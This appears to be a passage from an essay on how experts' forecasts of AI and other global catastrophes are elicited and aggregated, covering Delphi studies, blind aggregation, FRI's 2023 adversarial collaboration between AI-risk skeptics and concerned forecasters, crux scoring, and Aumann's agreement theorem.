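In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. Even with pragmatic safeguards, none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because the panel did not estimate a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon fits at least two categories. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Without assuming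 independence, the panel's averages are consistent with anything from 21.5%, if the smaller risks occur only when the largest does, to near certainty.

These numbers look far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe was defined. The tournaments required about 800 million deaths, whereas here a financial loss of $100 billion was enough, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. In a comment on the announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all causes instead of AI alone. If they would barely change, the panelists may have been describing dangers that exist with or without AI.

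The answer format may also have raised the figures. People who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put some in each, and an equal split would give the catastrophic box 20%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-ten-thousand chance can't easily express that in points. A repeat of the Delphi study could ask half the panel about the catastrophic level separately and have them answer in odds, the format that sharply lowered estimates in the public survey mentioned earlier.

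Saeri and colleagues list estimator selection among their study's limitations. They write that experts who nominate themselves for such surveys may be more concerned about AI than other experts, and that asking people only about their own specialties may have raised the estimates further, because specialists may be most worried about what they study. A panelist who knew about weapons but not inequality, for example, rated the weapons risk and skipped the inequality one, so the people rating each risk had chosen to work on it.

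The organizers did put one question to the whole panel, asking which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and centralization of power second, with 23.5%, much as in the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. The two questions differ too much for a comparison between them to measure selection. If all panelists had rated the severity of all 24 risks, the organizers could have compared each risk's specialists with the other panelists. With the existing data, they could compare the people they invited with those who nominated themselves, since both groups answered the same questions.

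The 95% intervals, like those in the XPT, do not account for any of this. The paper's results also do not show how far the estimates moved between rounds, although the data are public. Any such movement has to be interpreted carefully, because the organizers pre-filled panelists' previous answers to save them time, so only changing an estimate took effort.

### Pandemics and other catastrophes

When Beard and colleagues published their review in 2020, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk, though researchers had used it to choose which emerging issues in biological engineering deserved attention. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report on global risks combined workshops, a literature review and individual judgments, but not repeated rounds of estimates.

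An unpublished study of pandemics shows why anonymity matters in catastrophe forecasting. In 2018 David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They refused to let him quote them, because they thought that even discussing such an event could damage their reputations. Many of them initially disputed that it was possible. Manheim then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. After that they gave usable answers that agreed fairly well, and only one still considered the event impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it.

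The first answers probably understated what these specialists believed possible, and an ordinary survey would have recorded them. But Manheim's questions all pushed in one direction. An interviewer who asked instead why no disease in modern history has come close to killing a billion people might have moved the same specialists the other way. A Delphi study could put both challenges in writing, show them to the whole panel in random order, and keep the names secret.

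Beard and colleagues recommend Delphi or IDEA especially for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, whose method for arriving at probabilities they found opaque, and for AI risk, where most estimates came from surveys taken once and averaged. They rate structured methods above such surveys for rigor, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, but below them for accessibility, because the organizers need more time and skill. They reject a proposal to show a final panel the results of every other method, because the results would then lose their independence. Their recommendation is sound for anyone who wants a given panel's considered opinion, but it helps less with estimator selection. They acknowledge that a Delphi panel can still be biased by how its organizers chose the experts.

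### Hiding the answers from the analyst

In a Delphi study, the panelists do not know one another's identities, but the analysts who combine the estimates can usually see who gave which. They may drop an outlier from a rival institute because they assume the panelist misunderstood the question, but keep a similar outlier from a respected colleague. To prevent this, blind aggregation withholds names and affiliations from the analysts and requires them to fix the rule for combining the estimates before they see the data.

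Blind aggregation is modeled on blind analysis in physics. Experimenters often hide their result until they have settled every step of the analysis, either by adding a secret offset to the measurement or by concealing the part of the data where a new signal would appear. Otherwise they might look for mistakes only until the result matched their expectations. In a catastrophe survey, someone outside the project would replace the respondents' names with codes and withhold the answers. The analysts would write their program, test it on invented data, publish it, and then run it once on the real answers.

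The choice of aggregation rule can greatly affect the result. In the invented field centered on 1%, the median estimate is 1%, but a few high answers raise the mean to about 2.6%. Analysts who saw both figures could pick the one they preferred and find a respectable argument for it. They face similar choices about how to treat blank answers, people who left after the first round, and numbers that look like typing errors.

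The differences can be even larger when a question has several parts. Beard and colleagues mention that the product of a group's median answers to two questions can differ greatly from the median of the members' individual products. An example with three invented experts shows how large this difference can be.

| | Superintelligent AI is built | Extinction, if it is built | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
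| First expert | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second expert | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Third expert | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Median | 90% | 50% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 45%, while the median of the products is 0.9%. Two of the three experts think extinction is very unlikely, for opposite reasons, and multiplying the medians hides their agreement. Analysts should choose a method before they know which gives the higher number.

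Published Delphi studies leave room for such choices. Gordon and Helmer's panel on scientific breakthroughs did not agree on 39 items, and the organizers chose 17 of them for further rounds at their own discretion. Saeri and colleagues removed identities from the answers and kept anyone with competing interests out of the design and analysis. However, they define consensus in their methods section as more than 60% of answers falling exactly on the median, and in a supplement as more than 50%. This is probably a slip, which publishing the rule before the first round would have prevented. It does not affect the probabilities of catastrophe, which had no consensus threshold.

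None of the catastrophe surveys and tournaments described so far is known to have used both precautions. Using both would take little extra work, since the organizers already collect the answers online and would only need an outsider to hold them for a few weeks.

Blinding analysts to panelists' affiliations also hides the information they need to correct for who gives the estimates. Suppose half the panel comes from a risk-focused community whose estimates center on 9%, and half comes from the rest of the field, whose estimates center on 1%. Averaging everyone's log-odds gives about 3%. If the community makes up only 5% of the field, weighting the two groups by their true shares gives about 1.1%. The outsider who holds the data can label the groups A and B and supply their shares of the field, so that analysts can apply the weights without knowing which group is the risk-focused community.

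## Adversarial collaboration between concerned experts and skeptics

In an adversarial collaboration, unlike a Delphi study, people who openly disagree work on their dispute together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term for joint research by scientists with opposing views, who would otherwise attack each other's findings in print. Each side must show that it can describe the other's position fairly. Before collecting data, they also agree on which results would move each side toward the other. A neutral moderator often enforces both rules. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the core of the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

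One successful collaboration concerned money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and in 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project as facilitator. In 2023 they concluded that the plateau exists, but only among the least happy people. They attributed the earlier conflict to the 2010 questions, which were too coarse to distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already fairly happy.

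No data set of this kind exists for a dispute about extinction. The two sides can only look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers they expect to change their estimates, and many of those answers will not be known for years.

### The 2023 study of AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk as a follow-up to the XPT. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" where the original had "potential and pitfalls".

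The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes a permanent dictatorship over billions of people.

FRI recruited 11 skeptics from the XPT. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted 11 people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched among AI safety researchers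 and generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records in short-run forecasting.

The study lasted eight weeks. FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Part of the difference came from extra work for the skeptics, who read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. FRI therefore put more effort into presenting the case for concern to the skeptics than the opposing case to the concerned group.

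Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other camp, and FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. The two people summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges on the forum became combative.

The study was not fully neutral, although FRI's moderators belonged to neither camp. Open Philanthropy paid for it, suggested many of the concerned participants and much of the skeptics' reading, and was to supply the panel that would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Half of that panel was to come from its global health staff, which reduces the problem somewhat.

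### How far the estimates moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' estimates barely changed. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error upward. The group's median rose slightly while its mean fell, so it isn't clear that the skeptics as a whole became more worried.

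Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but only some of this was a response to the skeptics. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's recent release. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because international coordination and a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. A comparison group of concerned people who followed the news but took no part in the debate would have shown how much estimates would have fallen without it.

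FRI also asked about a less severe disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. That is a gap of 3.8 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 in the final forecasts of existential catastrophe. Disagreement over whether anyone would survive therefore accounts for some of the dispute, but not most of it.

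### Whether each side understood the other

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides had never really understood each other. To check this, FRI asked all 22 participants at the end of the study for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed nearly the same arguments to them. The skeptics correctly listed the concerned group's arguments about the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on companies to be careless.

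A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics, in describing the concerned group's case, left out the first argument on that group's own list, which is that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because this argument is the reverse of the skeptics' own main argument. The skeptics also gave much more prominence than the concerned group did to the argument that people should be cautious about terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely. Someone can accept that as a reason to act without raising their estimate of the probability.

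FRI staff compared the lists knowing who had written each one. A stricter test would remove the names and ask outsiders which summaries of the skeptical case came from skeptics. If the outsiders did no better than chance, it would be hard to argue that the concerned group had misunderstood the skeptics. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. A few participants complained that the other side misunderstood their arguments or the facts.

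Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument they have heard without understanding why someone else finds it convincing.

### Measuring how much a question matters

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best ones into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all were due to resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI worked out what their estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

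Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. It builds on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose someone's estimate changes from *q* to *p*. By the new estimate, the expected improvement in log score is

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

VOI averages this improvement over the two possible answers. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then

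VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

In FRI's example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance. If the crux occurs, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent with the starting point, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The expected improvements are 0.123 if the crux occurs and 0.0057 if it doesn't, so

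VOI = 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029.

For comparison, knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.25 × ln 4 + 0.75 × ln(4/3), or 0.562. The crux is therefore worth about 5% of that. FRI uses base-10 logarithms, which change the raw values but not the percentage.

FRI found roughly this. The most informative question on the list scored 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. For a skeptic whose estimate is 1%, a crux would score 9.5% if it had a 20% chance of occurring and would move the estimate to 3.37% if it occurred and to 0.41% if it didn't.

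Skeptics can't expect their estimates to change much in absolute terms. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1% or more, because a higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%. Small expected updates among skeptics follow from their low starting estimates and don't indicate closed minds.

### The questions that mattered to each camp

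The table gives group medians for some of the more informative questions. Before participants considered any of these questions, the median estimate was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
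| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause human extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

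For each camp, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the skeptics. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers became less worried. One skeptic explained that these researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, so a change in their views need not change his.

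Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated a change in their peers' views mainly as a sign that new evidence had appeared, and were not just deferring to them. Under either explanation, the finding matters for choosing who gives the estimates. If members of a community mostly update when other members do, their estimates will move together, and ten members who agree will provide much less information than ten independent opinions.

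Several popular topics had almost no value as cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data files, for example, a participant called Eve gave a 15% chance to a question about severe AI-assisted cyberattacks, but her estimate of existential catastrophe was 3% whether or not they occurred. The question may be important for other reasons, but learning the answer would not change her estimate.

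Over the longer period to 2070, the concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year, compared with 2% for the skeptics, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely. Ten thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence of dangerously capable AI, and others saw it as evidence that people could control AI well enough to profit from it.

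These conditional estimates are fragile. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The hour-long answers ranged from 6% to 90%. FRI also warns that, with so few participants, most cruxes can't be reliably ranked.

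### The best shared crux

A question can be informative for both camps without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) is the present distance between two people's estimates minus the expected distance once the crux has resolved. A positive VOD means that they expect to end up closer, and a negative one that they expect to end up further apart. FRI defines the distance as the sum of what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. This sum equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds.

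FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The question that did best overall was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the best shared crux for 49 pairs, counting its quick and longer versions together. The next best question was the best shared crux for seven.

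The median pair on this question were a skeptic and a concerned participant whom FRI calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, FRI combines the pair's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. In natural logarithms, the distance between Blake and Yael is now 1.135. It would be 1.603 if testers found the abilities and 0.923 if they didn't, so the expected distance is

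0.2217 × 1.603 + 0.7783 × 0.923 ≈ 1.074,

a reduction of a little over 5%. FRI reports that the crux would cut the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. That figure seems to come from applying the 5.35% reduction in log-score distance to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best shared crux would remove only about one point of disagreement.

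The gap in points between Blake and Yael can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. If they gave it the same probability, each of their estimates would on average stay where it is now, and so would the gap, as long as Yael remained the more worried of the two. Another pair, Flint and Riley, gave the crux chances of 1% and 55%, and resolving it would remove 23% of their disagreement. An ideal shared crux is one that two people interpret the same way but give very different probabilities. FRI's invented example is a pair who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. They agree that an economic boom by 2030 would make extinction very likely, but they give the boom chances of 1% and 44%, so finding out whether it happens would end almost all of their dispute. None of the real questions would have resolved nearly as much, because the skeptics would have remained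 skeptical even if the alarming event had happened.

The choice of scale also affects which answer seems to bring the two groups closer. FRI concludes that most of the convergence would come from testers finding nothing, since the median concerned participant would then drop from 25% to about 23%. On the log-odds scale, a positive finding would narrow the gap between the group medians more, from 5.8 units to 3.5, by raising the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1%. The expected reduction is still only about 4%, because the skeptics consider that finding very unlikely.

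One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, found parts of the wording unclear. The reader pointed out that copying a leading model onto new hardware could take a team of human engineers, which would make that requirement much harder than the others. The question also lets the testers set the standard for "effectiveness", so two people could agree on what a model had done and still disagree about whether the crux had occurred.

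Questions like these can resolve positively at any time before the deadline but negatively only once it passes, so early results will be disproportionately positive. For a pair like Blake and Yael, a positive result widens the gap. The 2024 report gives 2030 as the expected resolution year for most of the questions. The most useful follow-up would be to ask the same 22 people for new estimates as each crux resolves and check whether their estimates change as much as they had predicted. There is already some reason to doubt that they will. Concerned participants mostly did not expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers and the public were paying more attention.

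### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both camps about a wider range of outcomes. The bad outcomes included human extinction through misuse or AI itself, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Chance of at least one of these outcomes from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
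| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The last row comes from the median probabilities that none of the outcomes would happen, 60% and 70%. It doesn't equal the sum of the rows above because the median of a sum isn't generally the sum of the medians.

The camps' figures of 40% and 30% are close mostly because they cover a wider list of outcomes, and partly because they cover a longer period. In log-odds, the gap between the camps is 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100, 1.9 for the whole list by the same date, and 0.4 for the whole list over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues are therefore partly right to interpret the figures as showing that the camps differ more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will. The skeptics also had different harms in mind. Their median for a steep fall in well-being by 2100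 because people misuse AI was 4%, twice that of the concerned group. Their median for AI deliberately causing human extinction by then was 0.02%, compared with the concerned group's 12%.

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045 and the median skeptic by 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

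In interviews and written comments, skeptics explained why they expected such a long delay. The remaining 5% of tasks might be important and hard to automate, like the last problems with self-driving cars. Power over the physical world would depend on robots, which might lag behind software. People might also decide not to deploy the most capable systems, or find them too expensive. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the concerned group gave 4%. Many skeptics still did not consider the danger negligible. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies.

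### Different starting points

Much of the disagreement seems to have come from differences in how people reason about unprecedented events. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent, given how many large mammals disappeared after humans arrived.

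Each side also described its opponents' forecast as depending on a long chain of events. Skeptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 94% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. These results are close to the two camps' starting medians, and none of the individual steps looks unreasonable. The weak assumption in both calculations is that the steps are independent. If one failure makes the next more likely, the skeptics' calculation puts the risk too low, and if one success makes the next more likely,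 the concerned participants' calculation puts it too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics gave more weight to historical rates of change. FRI calls this a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. One reader of FRI's summary objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants also trusted such arguments on other subjects. If not, this could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. The difference in reasoning would then result from the two positions rather than cause them.

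A third reader thought the two groups' motives were unequal, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That is a plausible reason to suspect the researchers of bias, but superforecasters may be attached to their reputation for not being carried away by dramatic predictions. Asking both groups to judge unfamiliar arguments of the same form, on subjects where neither has a stake, would test these explanations better than further debate about AI.

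### Two camps chosen for their views

FRI picked the participants because they disagreed, so their estimates don't show how common either view is among experts, forecasters or anyone else. The median of all 22 final estimates is 2.2%, halfway between the highest estimate among the skeptics (2%) and the lowest among the concerned participants (2.4%). That median depends on how many people FRI recruited from each side. With 15 skeptics and seven concerned participants whose estimates fell in the same ranges, it would have been 2% or less.

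Recruiting participants by opinion also widened the gap. In the XPT, the medians for extinction from AI were about two log-odds units apart, while at the start of this study the medians for existential catastrophe were nearly six units apart. The definitions differ somewhat, but the thresholds of 1% and 10% account for much of the increase. FRI did not try to recruit people whose estimates fell between those thresholds, although they might have been the most useful participants. Someone whose estimate is 4% presumably finds both cases partly convincing and may be able to explain which parts of each they reject.

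The selection process also favored skeptics who were hard to persuade. They had already spent months debating these risks in the XPT and still gave estimates below 1%. Anyone whom those debates had persuaded to go higher would not have qualified. The skeptics' lack of movement in a second debate therefore probably understates how much other skeptics would change their minds. The concerned participants may have been firmly committed too, since FRI looked for people who could present that side clearly.

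Within these limits, the study helps separate knowledge from selection. The skeptics' estimates stayed near 0.1% after 80 hours of reading and discussion. They should have risen noticeably if the concerned group's higher estimates rested on facts and arguments that the skeptics hadn't encountered. The remaining explanations are selection and knowledge that people can't easily pass on in conversation, such as an intuition from years of work with AI models.

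FRI noticed differences between the camps that are consistent with selection effects. The skeptics met deadlines more often, spent longer on each question and answered email more readily, which suggests that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. Neither impression comes from a personality test. The skeptics may also have been more diligent because they had more time, or because FRI had chosen them from people who had stood out in a long tournament.

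A better design would first survey a whole field to get a representative estimate, then randomly select respondents with low, medium and high estimates for a collaboration to explain why they disagree. Organizers could also recruit some skeptics who had never debated the subject, and compare how much they and the veterans of the debate changed their estimates.

### Disputes about nuclear and biological risk

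Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether a similar project on another subject would produce as little movement. The dispute in biology between Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier over experiments with dangerous influenza strains would be a good test. Both sides used the same model, so their answers can differ only because they put different numbers into it. They could take each input in turn, such as how often laboratory workers infect themselves, and agree in advance on which accident records would settle it. This would be closer to Kahneman's original method than anything available for AI, because some of the evidence already exists.

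In FRI's study with the Open Nuclear Network, specialists and superforecasters disagreed much less about nuclear war than the two camps did about AI. A collaboration could divide the question into how often crises occur, how often they lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and how often one use leads to many. Historians can say a good deal about how often crises occur, but almost nothing about what follows a first strike between nuclear powers. If the two groups differed mainly about crises, archives could help resolve the dispute. If they differed mainly about escalation, they would, like the AI camps, have to look for cruxes in events that have not happened yet.

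## Whether opposing forecasters converge after exchanging arguments

In theory, two people who trust each other and start from the same assumptions will eventually agree on a probability if they keep telling each other their estimates. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT debated for months, but their estimates stayed far apart. The mathematics shows which assumption fails, and how much the continued disagreement can help separate the effect of selection (who gives the estimates) from the effect of knowledge.

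### Two theorems about agreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Priors are the probabilities a person holds before seeing some evidence, and posteriors are the probabilities they hold afterward. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

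In the proof, Ann and Ben share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for an event is 30% and Ben's is 20%. Ann would then hold 30% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, so the probability of the event across all those situations together is 30%. The same reasoning for Ben gives 20% across the same situations. Under a shared prior, the event can have only one probability across those situations, so the two posteriors can't differ.

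Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Ann tosses it once and gets heads, and Ben tosses it once and gets tails. Ann now gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, and Ben gives it 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses would also lead Ann to 2/3.

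*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that two people who keep telling each other their current estimates will eventually reach the same one. The proof assumes that they share a prior and that each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information.

An example from Aumann's paper shows how two people can come to agree by exchanging estimates even when one of them keeps repeating the same estimate. A number from 1 to 4 is drawn at random, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Ann knows only whether the number is in the lower or the upper half, and Ben knows only whether it is 4. Suppose it is 1. Ann says 1/2, as she would whatever the number was. Ben says 1/3, from which Ann learns that the number is not 4. Ann says 1/2 again, and Ben learns that the number is not 3, because if it were, she would now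 say 0. That leaves 1 and 2, so Ben changes his estimate to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such a standoff can last for any number of rounds before it suddenly ends, so a few rounds without movement don't prove that anyone is being unreasonable. But a single step almost always takes both people to the estimate they would have reached by pooling all their information, so four months of deadlock is very unlikely to be a standoff of this kind.

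Both theorems assume that people report honestly, update by Bayes' rule and trust each other to do the same. They also assume a common prior, the assumption that most clearly fails in catastrophe forecasting. Estimator selection sorts people partly by their initial views, so the two sides of a debate are likely to start with different priors.

Sharing evidence doesn't remove such a difference. Suppose one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both see evidence ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first moves to about 77% and the second to about 1%. Both have updated correctly, but they are still 5.8 log-odds units apart, and the gap in percentage points has tripled.

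The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities. Aumann conceded that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Aumann added that methods such as Delphi make sense if they let people exchange information indirectly, but not if the differences in their probabilities are "innate".

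That distinction is close to the one between knowledge and selection. An ideal discussion should remove the part of the gap between forecasters that comes from differences in knowledge and leave the part that comes from different priors. A real discussion is a much rougher test, because people may fail to pass on what they know or may change their estimates for reasons other than evidence.

### How much the gaps shrank

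Whether a debate brought forecasters closer together depends on how one measures the gap between their estimates. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

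| Gap between group medians | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| 2023 study, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| XPT, percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 52% |
| XPT, log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | 18% |

Log-odds are a better scale than percentage points for measuring whether people persuaded each other, because evidence that everyone interprets the same way shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The gap in percentage points can shrink even when nobody has moved toward anyone else's view. Suppose good news about AI policy cuts everyone's odds of catastrophe by a quarter. A person at 25% drops to 20%, and a person at 0.1% drops to 0.075%. The gap in percentage points shrinks by 20%, as much as it did in the 2023 study, although the two people still disagree just as much about everything except the news.

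Percentage points are the right scale for decisions whose stakes grow in proportion to the probability. A program that removes a tenth of the risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points if the risk is 25%, by 2 points if it is 20%, and by about 0.01 points at either of the skeptics' figures. A funder who averaged the two camps' medians would have valued the program about a fifth less after the debate.

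The choice of average also matters. Measured by the 2023 study's group means instead of its medians, the gap shrank by 16% in percentage points but by only 2% in log-odds.

Each scale can also mislead when forecasts are extreme. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. Zero has no log-odds, so an analyst who averages log-odds has to drop or replace these answers, while one who uses medians avoids this problem. Replacing the seven zeros with one in a billion rather than one in a million would lower the average log-odds of all 163 people by 0.3, which is two thirds of the narrowing between the groups.

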